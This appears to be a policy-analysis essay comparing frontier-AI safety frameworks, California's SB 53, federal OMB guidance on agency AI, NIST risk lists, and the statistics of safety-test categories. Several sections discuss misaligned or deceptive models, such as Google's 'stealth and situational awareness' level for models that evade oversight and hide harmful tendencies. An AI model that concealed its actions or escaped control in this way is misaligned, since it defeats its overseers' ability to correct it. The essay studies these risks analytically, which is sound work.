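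| Document | Categories with thresholds or tiers | Named, but exploratory or without set thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control (exploratory apart from self-improvement) | Harmful manipulation |
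| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | None |
| Anthropic, *Frontier Compliance Framework* (published December 2025) | Cyber offence; CBRN; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | None given in Anthropic's summary |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN; cyber; AI research and misalignment | Harmful manipulation (has a critical level, marked exploratory) |

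Biological and chemical weapons are the only harms listed under their own name on all five lists. Manipulation is on both compliance lists but on neither of the same companies' voluntary lists. Nuclear weapons are also on both compliance lists, but of those two companies' voluntary policies, only OpenAI's includes them, as a research category without thresholds. The compliance lists closely follow the four risks in the EU Code, but they also have to meet California's requirements.

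California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, often called SB 53 after its bill number, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

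- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's law excludes harm from information that people could get in much the same form from public sources other than AI models. This resembles OpenAI's "net new" test, but it covers only information. The law has no equivalent of the measurability test, so nuclear and radiological weapons count whether or not a company knows how to test for them. Its severity threshold is also far lower than the *Preparedness Framework*'s.

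OpenAI's compliance framework repeats some of California's wording. It uses the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion but does not mention serious injuries. Its loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. California lists such conduct separately from loss of control. The two are distinct, since a model can commit extortion on its user's instructions, without oversight of the details, while remaining under that user's control. OpenAI's cyber category is wider than California's because it includes helping human attackers who supervise every step.

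The law has added nuclear weapons to OpenAI's CBRN category without setting a threshold for them, and the company still promises only to research them. Legally requiring a developer to have a category doesn't enable it to measure the harms in that category, and a company that reports on "CBRN" may be reporting almost entirely on biology.

### Cyber offence at OpenAI and Anthropic

Cyber offence appears on four of the five lists. The exception is Anthropic's voluntary policy, whose thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Anthropic assesses cyber offence in its compliance framework, which has capability tiers, and names cybersecurity among the other areas it studies.

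On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI then applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra. It also began to monitor all use of the model with tools, which it had previously required only for certain training and testing. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

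OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It attributed these steps to the Hugging Face breach and to rapid progress in its research as well as to Astra, so the threshold was not the only reason for them. On 3 September, 27 days after the determination, it released Astra as a model at the Critical level, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms. The framework requires a halt at that level only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which, by its own judgement, it did in under a month.

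The cyber category also covers misalignment, which does not really belong in it. Of the three tracked categories, only cybersecurity has a High level that requires safeguards against a misaligned model, for large-scale use inside the company. The High level for biology requires safeguards against misuse and tighter security, and the one for self-improvement requires only tighter security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, welcomes the attention to misalignment but finds the thresholds worrying, especially the one for cyber. The worry makes sense, because setting that threshold too high would also delay OpenAI's main protection against models that act against its intentions. A deceptive model with modest hacking skills might not trigger that protection.

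Anthropic restricts cyber capabilities even though its voluntary policy has no threshold for them. It blocks some activities, such as developing ransomware, and lets security professionals apply for access to others. It gave its model Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners for defensive work under Project Glasswing, and then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These measures are substantial, and a company with a cyber threshold might have done less.

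The *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyber offence. It requires regular Risk Reports, but these only have to cover the threats that have thresholds, so Anthropic can choose whether to include cyber offence. Someone who wants to know what level of hacking ability would lead Anthropic to restrict its next model has to look in the compliance framework it wrote to satisfy regulators. If the law changed, Anthropic could rewrite that framework without changing its voluntary promises.

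### Google's merger of misalignment with AI research

Until April 2026, Google treated misalignment as a separate exploratory area. Version 3.1 of its framework combined it with machine-learning research and development, which here means a model's ability to speed up or automate the creation of better AI. Google says it combined them because this ability could worsen several other dangers, including misaligned models, misuse and disruption to society as a whole.

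The combined category has three thresholds. The lowest is a tracked capability level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The two higher thresholds are critical levels that concern research. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the other if it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

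The merger therefore joined the categories but kept separate thresholds, and misalignment has one only at the lower level. This affects what Google has to do:

| | Stealth and situational awareness (tracked level) | AI research (critical levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert before the model reaches the level | Not required | Yes, set slightly earlier |
| Assessment of remaining risk | Yes, repeated periodically | Yes, with a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) |
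| Protection against theft of the model | Whatever Google judges adequate | A recommended security level of 3 or 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation |
| Telling governments about serious unmitigated risk | No stated aim | Google aims to do so |

A model that manages software for an electricity company might be exceptionally good at hiding what it does from the people who monitor it, but mediocre at AI research. It would reach the tracked level, and Google would assess the risk and add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if it judged them necessary. But the model could become ten times better at hiding and still not reach a critical level, because neither critical level measures stealth. Google could also accept the risk because it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. That judgment would be hard to rely on, since a model this good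 at concealment might hide those tendencies.

The merger has advantages. The two risks call for many of the same safeguards, including limits on what a model can access, monitoring, audits and training the model to behave as intended. Both can also cause harm inside the company before a model is released, so it makes sense to apply one process to high-risk internal use. Google also set out a procedure for reducing and accepting the risk from stealthy models, which an "exploratory" label alone does not provide.

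OpenAI had done the opposite a year earlier. When it split its old category of model autonomy, it explained that self-improvement was a distinct risk that needed different tests from the other parts. Its reason for calling the risk distinct was that a hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities might be impossible to reverse. Anthropic also keeps the two apart. Its threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how people use a model. A model reaches the threshold if people rely on it heavily and it has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The electricity company's model might qualify if the system it ran were important enough, even if the model were bad at AI research.

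Google would lose little by adding a critical level for stealth to its combined category. It could keep the shared safeguards and the single process. A model that was dangerous only because it could escape control would then also need a safety case.

### Anthropic's split between known and novel weapons

Anthropic divides chemical and biological weapons by novelty and sets a threshold for each category. The threshold for non-novel weapons concerns people with only basic technical training, while the one for novel weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities but no world-class specialist. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

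Different attackers would get a model's help in different ways. In May 2025, Anthropic said that the danger at its lower CBRN threshold of the time was that large numbers of people would gain access to an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Anthropic therefore excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard had to withstand. A well-funded team, by contrast, may be able to steal a model or pay someone who can, and it needs to succeed only once.

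The safeguards reflect this difference, but less than one might expect. For novel weapons, Anthropic mainly promises to extend its existing protections, such as filters, to a wider range of uses. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early.

The larger difference is in what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Developers should guard against opportunistic theft for non-novel weapons, but for novel weapons their defences should hold against well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security roughly at RAND's level 4. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. Its firm commitments at the novel threshold are therefore wider filters and policy work, while the much stronger security remains an aspiration.

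Wider filters disrupt more legitimate research, which helps to justify the split. Requests for help with a known nerve agent are fairly easy to recognise, and few people have a good reason to make them. Work towards a new pathogen can look like ordinary research on vaccines or gene therapy, so a filter that catches it will also interrupt many legitimate scientists. With only one threshold, Anthropic would have to impose the wider filter as soon as a model could help an amateur, or else wait until a model could replace a leading specialist before guarding against misuse by amateurs.

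OpenAI draws a similar line within a single category. Its High level concerns novices and known threats, and its Critical level includes experts and new threats. The two approaches differ less in practice than it appears from their headings, since both companies attach separate duties to each side of the line. But calling them levels implies that models reach them in order, which may not be true. A specialised model for designing proteins might be very useful to an expert but useless to a novice who needs to be told how to keep a cell culture alive. An evaluator who tests for expert help only after a model has been shown to help novices would miss such a model.

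Anthropic has also changed its higher threshold. In March 2025 it depended on who was getting help, namely moderately resourced state programmes. The current threshold, revised in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", depends mainly on what those getting help are making and which expert they lack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the change. The same model could fall on a different side of the threshold after the revision, so results from before and after May 2026 are not directly comparable.

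The wording of the July 2026 policy gives a rough idea of where Claude models stood by then. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its protections for non-novel weapons, which implies that it already treated some models as needing them. For novel weapons it says what it "will apply", which suggests that the threshold was still ahead. If that reading is right, the split already mattered in practice, because Anthropic could protect against amateurs with known weapons without yet extending its filters to a wider range of biological research.

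## Merging two categories into one: US federal guidance

Anthropic split one weapons category into two. In April 2025 the US government did the reverse with the AI that its own agencies use.

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo known as M-24-10, set minimum safeguards for two classes of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was "a principal basis for a decision or action concerning a specific individual or entity" and that decision or action had a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. AI was "safety-impacting" if its output "produces an action or serves as a principal basis for a decision" that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic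 assets. A use could belong to both classes.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced the separate rights and safety classes with one category, "high-impact AI". This is AI whose output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any item in a list. The list combines civil rights and access to housing, credit and jobs, from the old rights class, with human health, critical infrastructure and strategic assets, from the old safety class.

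OMB also changed the scope when it merged the classes. An effect on rights no longer has to concern a specific person or organisation, so a tool that shapes policy for a whole town could now count. Harm to the climate or environment is no longer on the list of harms covered.

Apart from any paperwork it might save, there was a reasonable case for merging the two categories because some uses of AI fit both. M-24-10 had two lists of purposes, one that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting and one that they had to presume were safety-impacting. The entry on medical devices, diagnosis and treatment appeared word for word on both. Software that decides which patients a nurse should call first can injure someone by getting it wrong and can also give some groups worse care, so a hospital gains little from having to decide which is the real problem.

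### What agencies had to do before and after

M-24-10 required nine practices for both classes and six more for rights-impacting uses alone. M-25-21 has seven, which apply to every high-impact use.

| Duty | Safety-impacting (2024) | Rights-impacting (2024) | High-impact (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a signature from whoever accepts the risk |
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
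| Independent review | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Yes, with human review at least once a year | Yes, with human review at least once a year | Yes, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Staff training and human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seeking public feedback | No | Yes, including from affected communities | Yes, where appropriate |
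| Human review and appeals | No | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | No | Yes | No |
| Letting people opt out in favour of a human | No | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | No | Yes | No |

The merger added duties for some uses. In 2024, an agency whose AI affected only safety did not have to offer appeals or ask the public for feedback. Now it must do both "when appropriate." That qualifier covers cases such as software that watches a dam for cracks, where there may be nobody to appeal.

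Rights-impacting uses lost more protections. Suppose an agency's software flags a disabled veteran's benefit claim as probable fraud, and the agency stops the payments. Under M-24-10, the agency had to tell the veteran that AI had led to the decision and explain any right to appeal. It also had to check whether the software performed worse for some demographic groups, and stop using it for decisions if the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination. It did not have to offer an opt-out, because M-24-10 exempted fraud detection. Under M-25-21, the veteran can still appeal, but the agency doesn't have to mention the software. The veteran may therefore dispute the facts of the claim without ever learning that software flagged it.

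*Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists comparison of the two memos, describes this as a move from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterwards. That is mostly right, although M-25-21 still requires impact assessments to cover possible effects on civil rights and any plans to reduce unlawful discrimination. It also requires monitoring for effects that may violate civil rights law. But an agency can describe a possible effect without measuring anything, whereas M-24-10 specified what to measure.

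OMB could have merged the classes without dropping these duties. It extended appeals to all high-impact uses, with a qualifier, and could have done the same for notice, opt-outs and tests for disparities. The loss is better described as several deletions that OMB made in the same memo as the merger. The merger may have made them harder to notice, because rights-impacting uses no longer had a separate list of duties that readers could see getting shorter.

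Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the continuity between the administrations more striking than the change. The table supports that view for testing, impact assessment and monitoring, but offers much weaker support for it on provisions for people affected by a decision.

M-25-21 also exempts pilot programmes of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices, but agencies must let people opt in or out of a pilot when possible. People in a pilot may therefore lose the choice to avoid the AI once the agency adopts it for everyone.

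The merger also changed what outsiders can learn about federal AI systems. Under OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), agencies had to state whether each use was rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has a single question about whether the use is high-impact, so a researcher counting the systems that mainly threaten people's rights has to guess from the descriptions. The form also omits the earlier questions about notice, opt-outs and what the agency had done about disparities between groups.

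### The argument over "principal basis"

Under both memos, the duties apply only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports two objections to this test. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, argued that officials often can't tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision a person makes with its help. Friedler said they could much more easily tell whether it is part of the decision-making process.

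In M-24-10, Young used "principal basis" in the definitions and a broader phrase, "control or significantly influence", in the lists of presumed purposes. In 2025, OMB put "principal basis" into the presumption too. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) presents "principal basis" as the Trump administration's replacement for the broader phrase, but M-24-10 already contained both.

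In 2024, an agency had to presume that software was rights-impacting if it significantly influenced whom the agency hired. Only the agency's chief AI officer could override that presumption, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, an agency that believes its hiring software merely advises can conclude that the presumption never applied, so no one has to override it. OPM, the government's personnel office, notes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that not all uses of AI in hiring fall under the presumption. Even when the presumption does apply, an "appropriate agency official" can override it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. OMB receives the reasoning only if it asks, although agencies are supposed to publish a summary.

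The presumed purposes also shrank, from two lists of 14 each to one list of 15. Brookings noted in 2025 that the new list omits election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. The list also omits detecting emotions, monitoring students and making recommendations about child custody. Any of these could still be high-impact under the definition, but an official now has to justify including it, whereas previously someone had to justify leaving it out.

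Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the label just by saying that a person has the final say. It can still avoid the label by saying that the person relies mainly on other things, which is difficult for an outsider to check. Brookings found that software that helps FBI field offices triage threats lost its flag between the two inventories. An agent may well read each report and decide what to do about it, but the software affects which reports the agent reads first. If a serious report waits for a week at the bottom of the queue, the ranking looks very much like the principal basis for the delay. OMB's own account of AI risk includes systems that influence decisions nobody notices, such as one that "silently declines to take an action".

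Friedler's alternative would settle cases like this quickly, but it would cover far more software. It would include, for example, a search tool that an official consults before deciding a claim, because that tool is part of the decision-making process. With only one class and one set of duties, the broader test would require full impact assessments for many minor tools. Two levels of duty would reduce that problem. For instance, notice and basic testing could be required whenever AI contributes to a decision about a person, and the other duties only when AI is a principal basis for the decision.

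### Did the share of risky uses fall?

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, leaving out defence and intelligence. Roughly 16% of the uses in the 2024 inventory were in one of the old categories, and 12% of those in the 2025 inventory were in the new high-impact category. The figures need adjusting before the difference can be attributed to the new category.

OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses on 17 December 2024, of which agencies had flagged 227 as affecting rights or safety. The 13% share given by the government's chief information officer in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025) in January 2025 comes from these figures. By 23 January 2025, the inventory had grown to 2,133 uses and 351 flags. All 376 extra uses came from four agencies that had filed late (Education, Justice, Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration),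 and all 124 extra flags came from Justice.

The January figure is the better baseline because it is more complete, but the December figure of 1,757 is still in use. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) used it to report that federal AI use had more than doubled, while Brookings and FedScoop put the increase at about 70%. The share of flagged uses hardly fell when measured against the December baseline.

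| Calculation | Flagged uses | All uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as of December | 227 | 1,757 | 12.9% |
| 2024, as of January 2025 | 351 | 2,133 | 16.5% |
| 2025, as published | 445 | 3,611 | 12.3% |
| 2025, without NASA | 444 | 3,186 | 13.9% |
| 2025, with 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact but ruled out | 555 | 3,611 | 15.4% |
| 2025, with both adjustments | about 554 | 3,186 | about 17% |

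NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, only one of them high-impact. It told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much. It had started to list research and development projects, partly because the reporting requirements had changed. The 2024 rules excluded most research, while the 2025 rules include research meant to produce an AI application for the agency's own use. If NASA is left out of both years, the share falls from 16.6% to 13.9%, so the change in NASA's reporting accounts for about a third of the overall drop.

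Adding back the 110 uses that agencies ruled out is harder to justify, because chief AI officers could also rule uses out in 2024, and the 351 does not include any they excluded. Adding them back does show how much the comparison depends on those decisions, and with NASA removed as well, it turns the fall into a slight rise. The 17% is best read as an upper limit.

Another reporting change pushes the share in the opposite direction. In 2025 OMB let agencies report 20 common uses collectively instead of individually, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents and generating code. Hardly any of these would be high-impact, and agencies must still list separately any that are. Removing them from the total makes the remaining inventory look riskier than it would under the old rules. Correcting for this requires knowing how many separate entries the agencies would otherwise have made.

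### Differences between agencies

The share of flagged uses varies much more between agencies than between years. The Department of Veterans Affairs flagged 63% of its uses in 2024 and 59% in 2025. Homeland Security's share rose from 19% to 23%, and Justice's dropped from 52% to 36%. The Department of Health and Human Services flagged four of its 271 uses in 2024. In 2025, when it had the largest inventory in the government, it flagged two, according to FedScoop.

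Because of these differences, the overall share can fall even if no agency changes its standards. If the VA, Justice, Homeland Security and the other agencies as a group had each flagged the same share of their uses in 2025 as in 2024, the overall share would still have dropped to roughly 14.6%, because agencies with few risky uses added entries faster. This accounts for nearly half the fall, and Justice accounts for more than half of the rest.

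Some of the variation reflects what agencies do. A VA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that many of the department's uses are medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (*VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI*, 2025). The VA runs hospitals, and medical functions are on the presumed list. Health and Human Services funds and regulates much more than it treats patients, which could explain a low number, though two out of more than 400 seems very low for a department that also runs benefit programmes.

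Agencies also seem to apply the test differently. Government Executive's examples of high-impact uses include a voice bot for VA call centres, while the FBI's threat triage software at Justice is no longer flagged. It's hard to read "principal basis" in a way that includes the voice bot and excludes the triage software. Langevin adds that agencies have built very different procedures for making these decisions. Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying risky systems, while a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. was still working out how its AI governance body would operate. Agencies that do different work should expect to find different risks, but that doesn't justify using different standards of proof.

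The best evidence on individual systems comes from Brookings, which matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories by agency and name. Of the 207 matched uses flagged in 2024, 175 kept the flag and 32 lost it, while eight others gained one. The number of flagged uses in this group therefore fell by about 12%, to 183, whereas the flagged share of the whole inventory fell by about a quarter. NASA's new entries cannot affect this comparison, but the comparison may understate the change because systems that keep the same name are probably the ones that agencies have reconsidered least.

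In more than half of the 32 downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision, which was also a valid reason in 2024.

### Relabelling around the 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact uses or stop using the AI. They could also avoid the requirement by deciding that a use was not high-impact or was only a pilot.

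Several agencies changed their inventories around that time. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy had removed the high-impact label from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency had removed it from a records-management system. Neither change looks unreasonable. An office assistant, for example, is rarely the principal basis for a decision. The deadline was meant to make agencies retire systems that couldn't meet the requirements. The VA filled in the risk-management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them.

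Homeland Security missed the deadline and posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes changes that are harder to defend:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had published earlier.
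- The department also downgraded a database that immigration officers search when they screen visa applications, using facial recognition to detect fraud. It explained that the tool was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement reclassified a licence-plate tool as a pilot and deleted its safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". By the department's own account, the tool had been operational since September 2025.

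The department also moved one tool, a screening assistant at the Transportation Security Administration, into a higher-risk category and published its safeguards, so officials were not using the review only to reduce their obligations. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that when the department decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". The public therefore gets the least information about decisions to lower a system's risk category, which are the ones that most need explaining.

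A single class probably makes relabelling more attractive, because an official who removes the high-impact label removes every minimum practice at once. In 2024, nine practices still applied to a medical system that was both rights-impacting and safety-impacting if an official removed the rights label.

Keeping the label did not guarantee safeguards either. In April 2026 Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk-management information. Martorana's figures for December 2024 show impact assessments complete for more than 80% of flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Brookings counts a use with eight fields complete and one blank as lacking information. Martorana also reported that fewer than half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out,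 so some of the protections that M-25-21 removed had never been fully in place.

### What the merger itself did to the count

Merging the two classes would not by itself have changed the number of uses, because OMB's 2024 figure of 351 already counted each use in either class once. The fall in the share must come from other changes between the inventories, including the wording of the presumption, the officials who applied it, the agencies' mix of projects and the reporting rules.

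The new wording arrived with new political leadership, and M-25-21 opens by telling agencies to "lean forward" on adopting AI. An official who removed a flag from a law-enforcement tool in 2025 may have been responding to the narrower presumption, the easier procedure for ruling a use out, or a sense that the White House wanted fewer obstacles, and the inventory entry would look the same in each case. Asking one question instead of two could also affect the answer, because someone who has to consider rights separately might notice a problem that they would miss when asked about "impact" in general.

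An experiment could distinguish some of these explanations. OMB could give three groups of officials descriptions of the same 50 systems. One group would classify them under M-24-10, another under M-25-21, and the third under M-25-21's wording split into separate questions about rights and safety. If the third group flagged more systems than the second, the merger itself would be causing officials to miss some. The experiment would take much less work than filling in 3,611 inventory entries, and it would help drafters more than another year of inventory totals.

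### Twelve risks for generative AI

Federal guidance on AI models divides harms much more finely. The twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile, from July 2024, are:

- help with CBRN weapons;
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- breaches of data privacy;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias or homogenisation;
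- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and emotional attachment;
- threats to information integrity, such as large-scale disinformation;
- threats to information security;
- violations of intellectual property;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content;
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems that come in with other people's data, models or software.

An agency might treat a chatbot that advises people on their benefits as one high-impact use. Its problems fall under at least four headings in NIST's list. Inventing an eligibility rule is confabulation, giving worse answers to people who write in imperfect English is harmful bias, and revealing another claimant's details is a privacy failure. If staff stop checking the chatbot's answers because most are right, that is a problem of human-AI configuration. Each problem needs a different test, and the last needs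 a test of the staff as well as the model.

NIST can divide risks this finely because misclassifying one has few consequences. Its profile sets no thresholds, many of its suggested actions address several risks at once, and a company that files a problem under the wrong heading breaks no rule. OMB's category, by contrast, determines whether an agency may keep using a system, so people have reason to dispute every boundary in it. The two approaches work well together. Young encouraged agencies to draw on NIST's risk management framework for additional practices, and an agency could still use the twelve risks as a checklist after deciding that a use is high-impact.

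NIST's draft guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is much narrower. It covers the deliberate use of powerful general-purpose models to cause harm. The second draft, from January 2025, covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks in detail. These are close to two of the three categories that OpenAI tracks. The guidance excludes confabulation and unintended bias, even when severe, because they are not deliberate.

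The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main risk management framework. Extending the request to the generative AI profile would affect three of its twelve risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. The last two resemble what OMB removed from its rules for agencies when it dropped the environment from the definition and eliminated the duty to compare demographic groups.

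Removing the three headings would not merge their risks into the other nine. Some cases of bias could move to confabulation. A chatbot that misreads a dialect is also making factual mistakes, which a careful tester might catch under that heading. Disinformation would be harder to place. Confabulation covers a model that gets the date of an election wrong by accident, but not one that follows a user's instructions to write a thousand messages with the wrong date.

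## Deciding how finely to divide: what pooling does to test results

A team that tests a chatbot against NIST's twelve risks could report a failure rate for each risk, or pool all the answers and report one rate. The better choice depends partly on arithmetic. The figures below are hypothetical unless attributed to a source.

### What pooling hides and what dividing costs

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 dangerous prompts, 50 about biology and 950 about other subjects. The model gives harmful answers to 10 of the biology prompts and 10 of the others. The pooled failure rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, so the model passes if the company requires a rate below 5% for release. But the failure rate on biology is 10 in 50, or 20%. The pooled rate also depends on the mix of prompts. If the test had 500 prompts of each kind and the rates within each group stayed the same, the pooled rate would be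 about 10.5%, and the same model would fail.

Dividing test items into more categories makes each category's measured failure rate less precise. For a true failure rate *p* and *n* test items, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Suppose the team can test 600 items and the true rate is 10% for every kind of harm. With one category, the margin is 2.4 percentage points. With twelve categories of 50 items each, it is 8.3 points, so a category's measured rate could typically be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. Restoring the 2.4-point margin in every category would take 600 items per category, or 7,200 in total.

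A perfect score also means less in a small category. If a model fails none of *n* items, the team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.5% for 600 items but 6% for 50. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, giving each prompt five times. Seven models refused all 75 times, but the 95% interval for each model's refusal rate still extended down to 95.1%. That lower limit is too high if a model tends to give the same answer each time it sees the same prompt. The same method gives a lower limit of about 80% if only the 15 different prompts are counted.

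The precision a category needs depends on the failure rate that someone is willing to accept. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority set this rate first and that testers then check a statistical upper bound against it. They say that no major regulatory framework has set such a number. If one did, it would limit how finely testers could divide harms into categories. At an acceptable rate of 1%, each category would need about 300 items with no failures, so 600 items would be enough for only two categories.

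More categories also mean more false alarms. If each of twelve independent tests has a 5% chance of flagging a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The team could require stronger evidence before each test flags a model, but then it would miss more real problems. For severe harms, it seems better to keep the sensitive tests and treat a flag as a reason to run more items in that category.

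Partial pooling is a compromise that shrinks each subgroup's estimate toward a shared fit. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), which belongs to this line of work, notes that the right amount of smoothing is an open practical question. In the biology example, a method that gave equal weight to the biology rate and the pooled rate would report 11%. That is an improvement if the 20% was bad luck, but if the model really is worse at refusing biology requests, it makes a serious problem look about half as large. A tester who uses partial pooling for a severe harm should therefore publish the raw rate too.

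### Damage that falls between two thresholds

Dividing can also let a large harm stay below every threshold. Suppose a framework has separate categories for hacking and manipulation, each with a threshold of $1 billion in damage, the figure in California's law. Criminals use a model to break into a bank, causing $0.6 billion in damage, and then use the stolen records to trick customers out of another $0.6 billion. The damage totals $1.2 billion, but neither category reaches its threshold. Drafters can solve this without merging the categories by adding a threshold for the total damage from one incident.

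Capability thresholds have the same problem, and it is harder to fix. A model might be fairly good at finding software flaws and writing deceptive emails but fall short of the threshold for each. Together, the two skills could be enough to get into a company's network. The danger comes from using one skill after the other, so evaluators have to test the whole attack; they can't detect the danger by adding the two scores.

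### Three ways to score a merged category

A team that merges several harms into one category still has to decide how to score it. Suppose the category contains three harms, with failure rates of 2%, 4% and 30%. Averaging the rates gives a score of 12%, and using the worst gives 30%. If the team tests only one harm as a representative, the score could be any of the three rates.

Averaging test results across harms is sound when the aim is to estimate total harm and the weights reflect how often each harm occurs and how bad it is. Test sets rarely have such weights. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items) and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Their example uses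 Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, which refused 98% of test prompts about self-harm and 85% of those about sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 5.9% concerned sexual content. Multiplying the failure rates by these frequencies gives one unrefused request in about 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in about 110 for sexual content. But frequency alone would give almost no weight to biological weapons, so the weights must also include severity, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity.

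An equal-weighted average can also hide a very low score on one benchmark. HELM Safety, a Stanford suite, averages five benchmarks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), Grok-4 averages 0.84 out of 1 but scores only 0.40 on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Its other four scores are all at least 0.92. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found that almost every model passes almost every item in three of the suite's other sets of harmful requests, which helps explain the gap. Those sets raise every model's average and do little to distinguish between models.

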